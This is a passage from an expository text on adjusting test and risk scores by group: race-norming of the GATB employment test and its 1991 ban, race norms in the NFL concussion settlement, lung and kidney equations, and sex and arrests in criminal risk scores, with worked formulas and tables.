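Richard Seymour, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, looked at data from 47 jobs and concluded that the test underpredicted black workers' performance. The committee reviewing the test said that he was wrong, and that low-scoring white applicants were as likely to be wrongly rejected as low-scoring black applicants. But a larger share of black applicants had low scores, and the committee did not think a test's weaknesses should do the most harm to people already burdened by discrimination.

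### Deriving the performance-based adjustment

Fairness given performance calls for a slightly smaller adjustment than centring. Let m be the gap in average test scores and r the test's validity within each group, with scores and performance both measured in standard deviations. If one prediction line fits both groups, then

gap in average performance = r × m

Next, predict the test score from performance instead of the other way round. In each group,

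expected score = (group's average score) + r × (performance − group's average performance)

Now take two people who do the job equally well, one from each group. The group averages put the person from the higher-scoring group ahead by m. But the same performance is further above average in the lower-scoring group, by r × m, and this raises that person's expected score by r × r × m. The remaining difference is

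m − r²m = m × (1 − r²)

An office that adds this amount to every score in the lower-scoring group gives equally good workers the same expected score. For r = 0.3, the adjustment is

m × (1 − 0.09) = 0.91m

For a gap of 50 points, the office would add 45.5 points, compared with 50 under centring. If the test also overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by d, the adjustment shrinks by r × d. For a gap of one standard deviation and a d of 0.2, the adjustment falls from 0.91 to 0.85 standard deviations.

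The adjustment depends on the test's validity, not on any measurement shift. At a validity of zero, it removes the whole gap, and the test becomes a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. The adjustment shrinks as the test improves, removing 64 percent of the gap at a validity of 0.6 and none of it at a validity of 1.

The committee considered centring and the performance-based adjustment practically interchangeable because the GATB's validity was low. It slightly preferred within-group percentiles because an office could use them without estimating the test's validity for each job.

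### The estimated cost of adjusting

The committee calculated how each rule would affect the correlation between scores and performance, because the expected gain from selecting high scorers is proportional to that correlation. It assumed that 30 percent of applicants belonged to a minority, that they scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average than majority applicants, and that the office referred 20 percent of majority applicants. The table gives results for a test that predicts equally well for everyone and for one that overpredicts minority performance by about as much as the 72 studies suggested.

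| Ranking rule | Correlation, equal prediction | Minority applicants referred | Correlation, overprediction | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group score | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based score | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

Adjusting the scores lowered the correlation by about 10 percent in the first case and about 20 percent in the second. The National Academies committee considered this loss trivial for an employer that hired one applicant in three, but not for one with 10 or 20 good candidates for each job. It concluded that ranking by raw scores would harm minority applicants "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance.

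### The critics' case

Many personnel psychologists objected, including Schmidt, whose work had helped extend the test to all jobs. They argued mainly that the committee's rule conflicted with accurate prediction, because an imperfect test can be fair given performance only if it overpredicts how well the lower-scoring group will do. Gottfredson adds that other researchers had discredited this standard in 1976.

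Under within-group scoring, an office refers people who score equally far above their own group's average. The disadvantage is that the groups' gap in average job performance remains among the people referred. If the test has a validity of 0.3 and the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, the performance gap is 0.3 standard deviations.

Gottfredson simulated an adjustment that raised the black carpenters' scores until about the same share of good workers failed the test in both groups. The number of good black carpenters who failed fell from 8 to 2, but the number who passed and did the job poorly rose from 5 to 17. Of the black carpenters who passed, 55 percent would then do the job poorly, compared with 13 percent of the white carpenters who passed. The adjustment also created a new inequality among carpenters who did the job poorly, because 59 percent of the black carpenters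 in that group now passed, compared with 45 percent of the white carpenters.

But the carpenters are an extreme case. Supervisors rated 78 percent of the white carpenters and 36 percent of the black carpenters as good. If performance follows a bell curve, the two groups' average performance differs by about 1.1 standard deviations, almost three times the gap of about 0.4 implied by the averages for the 72 studies. In a typical job, the adjustment would let in fewer poor workers for each additional good one than it would among the carpenters.

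Another objection was that the adjustment often didn't help the people the committee had cited to justify it, good workers with low scores. The offices added points to every black and Hispanic applicant's score and then referred the highest scorers first. When an employer wanted only a few people, the minority applicants referred were therefore mostly those who had scored well for their group, not those with the lowest scores. The adjustment was also about twice as large for black applicants as for Hispanic applicants, and a good white worker with a low score got none. This criticism is correct, although no adjustment to test scores alone could identify the good workers among the low scorers.

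The critics also accused the committee of understating the GATB's validity, which made the adjustment look larger, and the resulting gap in job performance look smaller, than it should. Gottfredson argued that the committee overestimated the reliability of supervisors' ratings and did not correct for the narrower range of scores among people who already had jobs. The validity estimate affects the size of the adjustment less than it affects the performance gap. If the true validity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the performance-based adjustment would still remove 75 percent of the score gap, but the performance gap among people referred under within-group scoring would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

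Finally, critics said that the committee had presented a political choice as science. The committee had claimed "scientific grounds" for adjusting minority scores because selection errors fell more heavily on minorities. Mary Tenopyr pointed out that the testing profession's standards defined bias by prediction lines and did not endorse the committee's definition of fairness. Gottfredson argued that the committee had simply decided that rejecting a good black worker was worse than hiring a poor one, and should have stated how much weight it gave to each error.

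The critics were largely right on this point. The formula gives the size of the adjustment needed for fairness given performance, but it doesn't show that an employer should prefer that to fairness given the score. The committee had acknowledged in the same report that psychometrics, the science of testing, could not settle the question alone. The committee also gave moral and political reasons, citing the history of discrimination and the country's commitment to equal opportunity.

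Gottfredson makes a similar objection to banding when the employer sets the range of tied scores by how large a difference could easily be due to chance. The width of a band, in standard deviations, is

1.96 × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

For the Wonderlic, a widely used employment test with a reliability of 0.88, the band is 0.96 standard deviations wide. The average gap between black and white applicants is 0.97 standard deviations, so one band covers almost all of it. An employer that favours minority applicants within each band can therefore get results close to those of race-norming. Gottfredson replies that even when a difference in scores isn't statistically significant, the higher scorer is still more likely to do the job well.

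### The committee's own reservations

The committee did not endorse the scoring system as it stood. According to the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, the service had calculated the group averages from "idiosyncratic convenience samples", and the data for Native Americans were especially weak. The samples also consisted of people who already had jobs, but the offices used the averages to score applicants.

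Pooling workers from different jobs could also distort the averages, as the committee showed with a small example. In one job, four minority workers average 14 points and two majority workers average 20. In another, two minority workers average 17 and four majority workers average 23. The gap is 6 points in each job, but the pooled averages are 15 and 22, a gap of 7. The extra point arises because the minority workers are concentrated in the lower-scoring job.

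The gap also varied between jobs. Its median across the 72 studies was 0.85 standard deviations, but it was below 0.65 in a quarter of the jobs and above 1.10 in another quarter. A single national adjustment was therefore too large for some jobs and too small for others.

The committee suspected that the test itself might contribute to the gap. Its time limits were so short that nobody could expect to finish, and preliminary evidence suggested that this might affect racial groups differently. Coaching people to fill in the remaining blanks in the last minute could also raise their scores. The committee called for a less rushed test, which might have reduced any measurement error directly.

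It also said that giving applicants their percentiles without telling them about the separate groups was deceptive. It recommended reporting both the within-group percentile, with the group named, and the applicant's chance of performing better than the average worker, calculated on the same scale for everyone. At a validity of 0.3, a black applicant at the 84th percentile of their group and an "other" applicant at the 50th percentile of theirs would both have a 50 percent chance. The second figure would also show employers how weakly the test predicted performance, since someone at the 16th percentile of the whole population would still have a 38 percent chance.

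To protect majority applicants, the committee proposed referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer asks for four people. The top four in the raw ranking are three white applicants and one black applicant, and the top four in the adjusted ranking are one white applicant and three black applicants. The office would refer all six people who appear on either list. Nobody would lose a referral because of the adjustment, but the committee admitted that each majority applicant would face more competition for the job.

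### The end of within-group scoring

The adjustment became a public scandal in the summer of 1990, after someone leaked Virginia's conversion tables to a Richmond newspaper. A state politician named Agee complained that the same score would put a white applicant at the 47th percentile and a black applicant at the 87th, and accused the state's employment commission of "purposely falsifying test results" (Roanoke Times). Another legislator, Frank Hargrove, asked the commission to tell applicants about the adjustment and to give employers the raw scores.

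In July 1990, the Labor Department proposed suspending the test for about two years while it did more research. It received comments from 1,523 respondents. Many opposed the suspension, including employers, unions and professional associations of psychologists. Some argued that the system helped employers find qualified minority workers. Groups representing particular kinds of workers generally supported the suspension. Civil rights advocates who had backed race-norming argued that the test's errors fell most heavily on minorities and that there was evidence of cultural bias in how offices gave the test.

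Meanwhile, the committee's reasoning had spread beyond the employment offices. According to Gottfredson, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, used it to press several large companies to race-norm their tests. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. When this came to public attention, the sponsors of a new bill were already trying to show that their bill would not lead to racial quotas, and they agreed to ban race-norming.

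The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill with the ban in June 1991, and Jewish organisations that disagreed about the rest of the bill praised that provision (JTA's *House adopts civil rights bill but may have lost jewish backer*). The Senate passed its version by 93 votes to 5 (Education Week, 1991). The resulting Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers and employment offices from adjusting test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

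In December, the Labor Department ordered an immediate end to within-group scoring. It did not suspend the test, but recommended that offices treat scores as only one factor in choosing whom to refer. It also announced $6 million for research to improve the test.

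## Group norms in medicine, injury compensation and criminal risk scores

The 1991 ban on race-norming applied to employment tests but not to medicine. Doctors and psychologists continued to compare black patients' results with averages for black people, and courts and benefit plans used those comparisons to decide who should receive money. In the employment offices, the adjustment helped black applicants by raising scores that could otherwise have kept them from getting a referral. Raising someone's score on a dementia test can harm them, because a low score can entitle them to help.

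### How race norms worked in the NFL settlement

In 2015 a federal judge approved a settlement between the National Football League (NFL) and more than 20,000 retired players over brain injuries from concussions. Players had to take a series of cognitive tests, and payouts depended on their age and degree of impairment (Starr 2023, *Statistical Discrimination*). The aim was to measure how far each player had declined, but none had taken the same tests before his career, so the average score of a reference population was used in place of his earlier score.

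Two black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, described the scoring in a lawsuit. According to Henry and Davenport (2020), in *Class Action Complaint for Money Damages*, a player's scores had to be about 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations below the expected level for early dementia, and 2 for moderate dementia. Testers converted raw scores into T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population:

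T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − reference average) / (reference standard deviation)

This is the standardising formula from earlier, with 50 in place of the overall average. Suppose a player scores 42 on a memory test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The averages in the table are invented.

| | White norms | Black norms |
|---|---|---|
| Reference average | 60 | 54 |
| T-score for a raw score of 42 | 32 | 38 |
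| Distance below the expected level | 1.8 standard deviations | 1.2 standard deviations |
| Raw score needed for moderate dementia | 40 | 34 |

The player meets the threshold for early dementia on this test under white norms, but under black norms his score would have to fall about another five points to reach it. The real criteria required a pattern of low scores on several tests, not just one.

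The league defended the adjustment in 2020 as a way to ensure players were, in words Starr quotes, "treated fairly and compared against comparable groups". Supporters of centring make the same argument, and it is stronger here than in lending. A lender needs to know how much of a group gap is real, while a tester measuring a decline needs to know only that the gap existed before the injury. Whether the gap came from worse schooling or a badly designed test, it lowered the earlier and present scores equally, so it cancels out.

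But it cancels out only on average. If the player in the example would have scored 60 before his career, he has lost 18 points, but his loss measured against the black norms is only 12. With these invented figures, about 27 percent of the black reference population score 60 or more, and the black norms would understate any loss they suffered. White norms can overstate loss instead. About 8 percent of healthy people in the black reference population would score below 40, and so appear to have moderate dementia on this test, compared with about 2 percent of healthy white people.

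That risk of misdiagnosis was the original reason for the norms. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* dates their use in training and practice to at least the 1990s, and says they assumed that race could stand in for socioeconomic factors that affect cognition. But a professional footballer may have little in common with the average person in a reference sample. Starr notes that the league gave players entering its draft a cognitive test, the Wonderlic, without adjusting the scores for race. A short employment test would give only a rough baseline, but it would be based on the player's own earlier performance.

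Katherine Possin, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed measuring the social factors directly. Her list included quality of education, literacy, parents' schooling and childhood hardship (Leigh, 2020, *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia*). She also wanted doctors to diagnose dementia from a full examination instead of a formula, partly because cognitive tests often miss the changes in personality and behaviour that follow repeated head injuries.

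### The challenge and the rescored claims

Henry and Davenport had each got different results under the two sets of norms. In 2017 a settlement-approved doctor found that Henry's scores met the criteria for moderate dementia in two areas of cognition, but the administrators denied his claim. A second clinician examined him in 2019, adjusted his scores for race as well as age, education and sex, and found that he didn't qualify in any area. Davenport won an award after a doctor scored him without black norms. The NFL appealed, recalculated his scores using those norms and argued that he had no qualifying impairment.

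The settlement did not strictly require race norms, as court-appointed officials confirmed in Davenport's case. But the program's manual recommended them, and clinicians told colleagues that anyone who departed from the formula faced repeated inquiries, according to ABC News' *Judge orders NFL, class counsel to ‘address the concerns’ about race-norming*. ABC News also obtained an analysis of 85 black players' scores that a neuropsychologist had prepared for a players' lawyer. Thirty-four of the men qualified for payouts when scored as if they were white, but only 10 did with the recommended adjustment. The sample wasn't random, so the same proportions may not hold for all claims.

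In March 2021, Judge Anita Brody dismissed the lawsuit as an improper attack on the settlement, but ordered the league and the players' lead lawyers to address the problem. The NFL promised that June to end race-norming, and the parties agreed on new rules in October. The rules prohibited any race norms, black or white, according to Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*. Brody approved them in March 2022, and Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Fix to Stem Race Bias in NFL Concussion Deal* (2022) put the possible cost to the league at $100 million or more.

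In the first results, which came that August, the administrator had rescored the tests of 646 black men, and 61 of them now counted as having early to moderate dementia, with awards averaging more than $600,000. Nearly 250 others had milder dementia and qualified for up to $35,000 of further testing and treatment. According to the Associated Press's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022), these men had the best chance of success because they had met every other requirement and would have qualified if they were white. The success rate among the thousands of other black players is therefore likely to be lower.

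In June 2021, the league's separate disability plans told their doctors to stop using race adjustments, but did not revisit earlier decisions. Players sued in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026), the plans agreed in May 2026 to rescore the tests of non-white players who had sought benefits for cognitive impairment since 2012. The plans denied wrongdoing, and the parties did not know how many players would gain. The players' lawyers announced in Beasley Allen's *NFL Players’ Disability Class Case Receives Preliminary Approval* (2026) that a judge had given preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 16 September 2026.

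Starr found similar adjustments in other parts of the legal system. Since 2002, the Supreme Court has barred states from executing people with intellectual disabilities, and a low IQ score is part of the evidence for such a disability. Prosecutors have repeatedly asked courts to adjust black and Hispanic defendants' scores upward for race. Courts have allowed it, and some of these defendants have been executed. If an expert adds 10 points to a score of 68, for example, it rises to 78, well above a cutoff of 70.

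Courts also use group averages to calculate compensation for lost earnings. When a child dies in an accident, no one can know what that child would have earned, so the court uses the average for the child's group. Because black women have earned less on average than white men, the family of a black girl will usually receive less than the family of an otherwise identical white boy.

### Lung function

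A spirometer measures how much air someone can blow out. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and for decades they also adjusted for race. According to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, older equations multiplied the expected value by 0.88 for black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, replaced these factors in 2012 with separate equations for racial groups, but the expected values for African Americans were still 10 to 15 percent lower.

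The group published a race-neutral version in 2022. It uses what is effectively a weighted average of the racial groups, so everyone of the same age, sex and height has the same expected value. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended switching to it in April 2023.

The choice of lung norms can change an American veteran's disability pay. On the main measure, the air someone blows out in the first second, a veteran at 56 to 70 percent of the expected value gets a 30 percent disability rating, and one at 71 to 80 percent gets a 10 percent rating. Suppose the expected value for men of a certain age and height is 4 litres with white norms, 3.52 litres with black norms and 3.8 litres with the race-neutral equation. Switching to the race-neutral equation moves a black veteran who blows out 2.6 litres from 74 to 68 percent of the expected value, which raises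 his rating from 10 to 30 percent. A white veteran who blows out 2.75 litres goes from 69 to 72 percent, so his rating falls from 30 to 10 percent.

In 2024, James Diao, a doctor in Boston, and colleagues estimated what would happen if the whole country switched to race-neutral lung function equations. The table shows some of their results, as reported in Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race Neutral Lung Function Equations Would Affect Disease Classification*. Non-obstructive impairment means the lungs move less air than expected without signs of blocked airways, and it often leads to further tests.

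| Effect of the race-neutral equations | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with non-obstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.3 million |
| People whose lungs disqualify them from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | +$1.1 billion | −$524 million |

The firefighting figures count adults who would fail the medical standard, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the estimates and expected a smaller effect. The professional societies can't enforce their recommendation, so each hospital or agency decides whether to switch.

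In the hospital records studied in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), the new equations raised the rated severity of disease for 22.8 percent of black patients and lowered it for 0.3 percent. They lowered it for 19.3 percent of white patients and raised it for 0.2 percent. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that at a hospital serving many poor patients, 14.7 percent of black patients' tests changed from normal to abnormal on the main measure and none changed from abnormal to normal.

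Reclassification alone doesn't show which equations are right. Diao and colleagues compared how well the equations with and without race adjustment predicted symptoms, new lung disease and death, and found almost no difference. For each outcome, the two versions differed by at most about one percentage point in how often a person who had the outcome got a worse lung score than a person who didn't.

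Better evidence comes from black patients whose results are abnormal only under the new equations. If black people's lungs were naturally smaller but just as healthy, these patients should do as well as those with normal results. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) found that their lung function instead followed the same course over time as that of black patients whose results were abnormal under both versions. It also cites research in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality regardless of race. *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* (2023) reviews studies in which differences in body proportions did not explain the gap, and points to pollution and social conditions as neglected causes. At least part of the gap therefore seems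 to be real illness, which race norms hid by treating it as normal for the group.

The new equations make black patients' lung results look worse, which can help them get treatment but can also harm them. A black applicant to a fire department may now fail the medical exam with lungs that would have passed a year earlier. Insurers may use the same results to set premiums, and a surgeon may refuse to remove a tumour from a patient whose lungs look too weak for the operation.

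Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments* describes a 2025 article by Khazanchi and colleagues, who argue that workers deserve a remedy if race-based equations understated their lung damage and so reduced their compensation. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) defend the move away from race-specific equations in their letter *Author Reply*, but accept that shared genetic and environmental factors may explain some differences between populations. They argue that every reference equation has limits, and that doctors should reconsider decisions that depend on a fixed threshold.

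### Kidney function

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The standard equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for black patients, because black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured rate of filtration. The adjustment could delay a transplant, because American patients can start to build up waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A white patient with an estimate of 18 gained waiting time, but a black patient with the same blood test result had an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and did not.

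In 2021 Inker and colleagues published a replacement that does not use race, in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They compared the old and new equations with direct measurements of kidney filtration, in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size.

| Equation | Typical error, black patients | Typical error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
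| 2009, race adjustment left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overestimated black patients' kidney function. The new one underestimates it by almost the same amount, and has a larger error than the old one for everyone else. The difference between the groups' errors has grown from 3.2 to 7.5. By the standard of equal accuracy, the race adjustment was therefore better than none, although it was too large. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, improved accuracy and narrowed the difference between groups without using race.

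The choice between the equations depends on which mistake does more harm. Overestimating kidney function can keep someone off a transplant list, while underestimating it can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug or reject a healthy relative as a kidney donor. To correct the first mistake, the American transplant network required hospitals from January 2023 to restore the waiting time that black candidates had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years, the Associated Press reported. According to Starr, the federal Bureau of Prisons also used race-adjusted kidney scores when black inmates with kidney disease asked for medical release, and one of them sued in 2022.

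### When a race adjustment helps

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson studied models that predict colorectal cancer partly from whether a patient's relatives have had it. Removing race from these models would harm black patients, whose family histories are less reliable, for example because relatives with poor access to care may never have been diagnosed.

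Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history of the disease. People with a family history have a 10 percent risk and everyone else has a 2 percent risk, so the average risk in both groups is 3.6 percent. The records are complete for group A but miss half of the family histories in group B. One in nine people in B with no recorded history therefore has an unrecorded one, so the average risk among people with no recorded history is about 2.9 percent in B, compared with 2 percent in A. A model that ignores group gives all of these people the same risk, about 2.5 percent. Its average prediction is 4.0 percent for A and 3.2 percent for B, although the groups are equally at risk.

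A model that includes race can correct this. Centring would come close too, because the whole gap in predicted risk comes from measurement error. It would raise the predicted risk of everyone in B by about 0.4 percentage points, which is nearly right for people without a recorded history but wrong for those with one, whose predictions were already accurate.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson tested the idea on 77,836 adults in the southern United States who had no history of the disease when they joined a long-running health study. A recorded family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for black participants. A model that used only standard risk factors underpredicted black participants' risk. Adding race improved the overall fit, made the ranking of black participants by risk more accurate, and raised the share of black people in the high-risk group, whose members might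 then get earlier screening.

In this adjustment, the researchers let later cancer diagnoses determine the size and direction of the correction, whereas the race norms for dementia and lung function treated each group's average as healthy, whatever the reason for it. Because the method depends on those diagnoses, the model would understate black participants' risk, even with race included, if doctors also missed more of their cancers.

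### Sex in criminal risk scores

Judges and probation officers in the United States use risk scores to help decide how closely to supervise someone, and sometimes how to sentence them. Starr notes that the formulas don't usually include race but often include signs of poverty. Some include sex, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*, tested the effect of leaving sex out of a risk formula. They studied 14,310 federal offenders whom probation officers had scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. The score predicted new arrests well for both sexes, but at any given score, the arrest rate for women and men combined was higher than the rate for women alone. A judge who relied on the combined rate would treat women more harshly than their risk justified.

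Centring would make this worse. The women's average score was already 0.32 standard deviations lower than the men's, which the men's longer criminal records fully explained. To remove this difference, an agency would have to raise women's scores or lower men's, even though the original scores already overstated women's risk. An accurate correction would instead lower women's scores relative to men's, widening the gap.

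In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of a defendant's sex in risk scores. After Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges, the trial judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because it took account of his sex. The court ruled against him. It accepted that including sex made the score more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in sentencing him. It also said that a score must not determine the sentence, and required written warnings about the tool's limits.

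Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and its maker kept the method secret. The state said the tool compared each person with a reference group of the same sex, which could mean either of two methods. If a tool predicts arrest rates separately for women and men, a woman receives a lower predicted risk than a man with the same record, which is the correction that Skeem and colleagues' results support. If it ranks people only within their own sex, the average woman and the average man receive the same rank despite their different risks. This second method is a form of centring, so only the first supports the court's argument that using sex makes the score more accurate.

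### Why arrests are a doubtful measure

By the usual test, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment was fair to both black and white offenders, though not to women. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, studied 34,794 federal offenders and found that black and white people with the same score had essentially the same probability of arrest. Black offenders scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, and criminal history accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

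An arrest depends on the police as well as on the offender. Suppose 40 percent of people in both group A and group B reoffend, and the police arrest half of the reoffenders in A and three quarters of those in B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20 percent for A and 30 percent for B. The recorded rates would be the same if 40 percent of A and 60 percent of B reoffended and the police arrested half of the reoffenders in each group. Subtracting each group's average would correct an error in the first case and hide a real difference in the second, and arrest records can't show which case is true.

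Drug crime is a real example of the first case. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared police records from Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods with mostly non-white residents. Past arrests also count towards the score as criminal history, so heavy policing can raise both a person's predicted risk and their chance of another arrest, which then seems to confirm the prediction.

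This affects the interpretation of Johndrow and Lum's experiment in Florida, in which adjusting for race reduced overall accuracy only slightly but gave more white defendants who were not re-arrested a high-risk label. The researchers used arrests to measure both effects. If the police miss more white reoffenders, some of those white defendants did reoffend, and the label was correct for them. In the first of the two cases above, a quarter of the people in A without a new arrest had committed another crime. The adjustment could therefore have reduced accuracy by less than the researchers measured, or even improved it.

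Arrests for violent crime are probably a better measure of offending than drug arrests, because a victim or witness usually reports the crime and the police have less choice about where to look. A tool that predicts only violent arrests would therefore compare racial groups more fairly, although these arrests are rarer and harder to predict. Arrest data may also distort comparisons between men and women. If the police are more lenient with women, part of the overprediction that Skeem and colleagues found comes from crimes that never led to an arrest.

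### What a low score brings, and where the gap comes from

Centring always moves the lower-scoring group up. Whether that helps its members depends on what a low score leads to.

| Decision | What a low score brings | Effect of group norms on the lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Employment office referral | Refusal | More referrals |
| Medical exam for firefighters | Refusal | More people pass |
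| Dementia payout | Money | Fewer payouts |
| Veterans' disability pay | Money | Lower payments |
| IQ test in a death penalty case | Protection from execution | More people eligible for execution |

A high risk score brings a penalty, so centring helps the group with the higher average rather than the lower one. Group norms can also both help and hurt the same person. Race norms help a firefighter with weak lungs when he applies for the job, but hurt him when he claims a disability pension.

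So whom an adjustment helps doesn't show whether it is accurate. That depends on the cause of the gap and the purpose of the score. If a lung test is meant to find people who need treatment, a difference caused by polluted air should count in full, because the damage is just as harmful when it is common in the patient's neighbourhood. If the test is meant to show how much damage one employer caused, a difference that existed before the worker took the job should not count. Even then, race is a poor measure of the earlier difference, because some black workers grew up with clean air and some white workers didn't. A test of the worker's own lungs from before the job would measure it directly, whatever the worker's race.

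## Ways to correct a score without using group membership at the decision

A lender can also try to correct a score while giving the same answer to any two people with the same data. If the lender knows only that Ana and Ben both score 660, it can't raise one score without raising the other by the same amount. To correct the score, it therefore needs more information about each applicant or different weights on the features.

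### Repairing the measure

One way to correct a score is to record the information it is missing. In the earlier example of unrecorded rent, centring raised everyone in B by the same amount, although only the renters' scores were too low. If the credit agencies recorded rent instead, the renters in B would gain the points they were missing, as would renters in A with the same problem, and homeowners' scores would stay the same.

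New data help these people only if some of the data are favorable. If landlords and phone companies report only missed payments, their records can lower a score but never raise it. Bank-account data show regular income and savings as well as overdrafts, but applicants usually have to agree to share them. People with healthy accounts have the most reason to agree, so a lender may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign.

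The evidence from mortgage lending is mixed. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, more precise scores narrowed the gap in approval rates, but adding real payday-loan records did not narrow the gap in accuracy. Bank data might reveal some risks that credit files miss, such as unstable income, but using it would lower some minority applicants' scores and raise others.

A lender can also fix a faulty feature. Length of credit history understates how reliably recent immigrants repay, but it helps predict default for other people. Counting immigrants' years of credit in their previous country would correct this error while keeping the feature.

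Changing the outcome label would have made a large difference to the hospital score that used cost of care to measure need, but it made little difference when the Federal Reserve tried narrower definitions of default.

### Pope and Sydnor's method

Leaving group out of a model doesn't stop other features from standing in for it. If members of B default more often and are also more likely to rent, the model will count renting against people partly because renters tend to belong to B. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove this effect and still use the feature. The modeller first fits a model that includes group, coded as 1 for B and 0 for A:

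predicted risk = a + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + c × (group)

To score people, the modeller then gives everyone the average value of group:

score = a + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + c × (average of group)

If half the population belongs to B, that value is 0.5 for every applicant. The score doesn't depend on the applicant's own group, so two people with the same data get the same score.

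To see what changes, consider a feature that is unrelated to the other features. If the modeller leaves group out, the feature's weight becomes

b + c × (change in the share belonging to B when the feature rises by one)

The second term arises because the feature acts as a proxy for group. Including group when fitting the model leaves only b, which measures how well the feature predicts risk among people in the same group.

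Suppose A and B are the same size, and 25 percent of A and 75 percent of B rent. In each group, 20 percent of renters and 20 percent of owners paid a bill late last year. The risk of default, in percent, is

2 + 10 × (paid late) + 2 × (rents) + 4 × (belongs to B)

Three quarters of renters belong to B, compared with one quarter of owners, a difference of 0.5. A model that omits group membership therefore gives renting a weight of 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, while Pope and Sydnor's method keeps it at 2. Both give late payment a weight of 10, because it is equally common in both groups.

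The table gives predicted risks for people who made no late payments. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true risks.

| Model | Renter in A | Renter in B | Owner in A | Owner in B | Gap between group averages | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group included | 4% | 8% | 2% | 6% | 5 points | 0 |
| Group left out | 7% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 2 points | 1.7 points |
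| Pope and Sydnor | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 1 point | 2.0 points |
| Group and renting left out | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Centred features | 6.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 0 | 2.5 points |

Pope and Sydnor claim that their method keeps more accuracy than banning features that correlate with group, and here it does. It is still less accurate than leaving out only group membership. For example, 7 percent of renters with no late payments default, since most of them belong to B, but the method predicts 6 percent.

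The model with centred features also gives renting a weight of 2. It then removes the whole gap by measuring renting relative to the share of renters in each person's own group, whereas Pope and Sydnor's method leaves the one-point gap that comes from renting. Centring predicts a lower risk for a renter in B than for a renter in A, although the true risk is 8 percent for the renter in B and 4 percent for the renter in A.

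These errors depend on the recorded defaults being right. If the four extra points for B came from false reports of default, renters would be two points riskier than owners in both groups, and group membership would make no difference to risk. Pope and Sydnor's method would then rank everyone correctly, while centring would rate members of B one point too safe compared with members of A.

Giving everyone the average value of the group variable fails when the error is in the features. Suppose everyone in B has a credit score 60 points too low. Members of B would then repay more often than other people with the same score, and a model that includes group would correct for this. Giving everyone the same group value removes that correction.

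### Results in court data and insurance

Pope and Sydnor illustrated their method with data from an American programme that uses statistical profiles to direct unemployed people to job-search services. Other researchers tested it on 264,379 New York City cases of black and white men released before trial from 2008 to 2013. They predicted who would miss a court date and simulated releasing the half with the lowest predicted risk.

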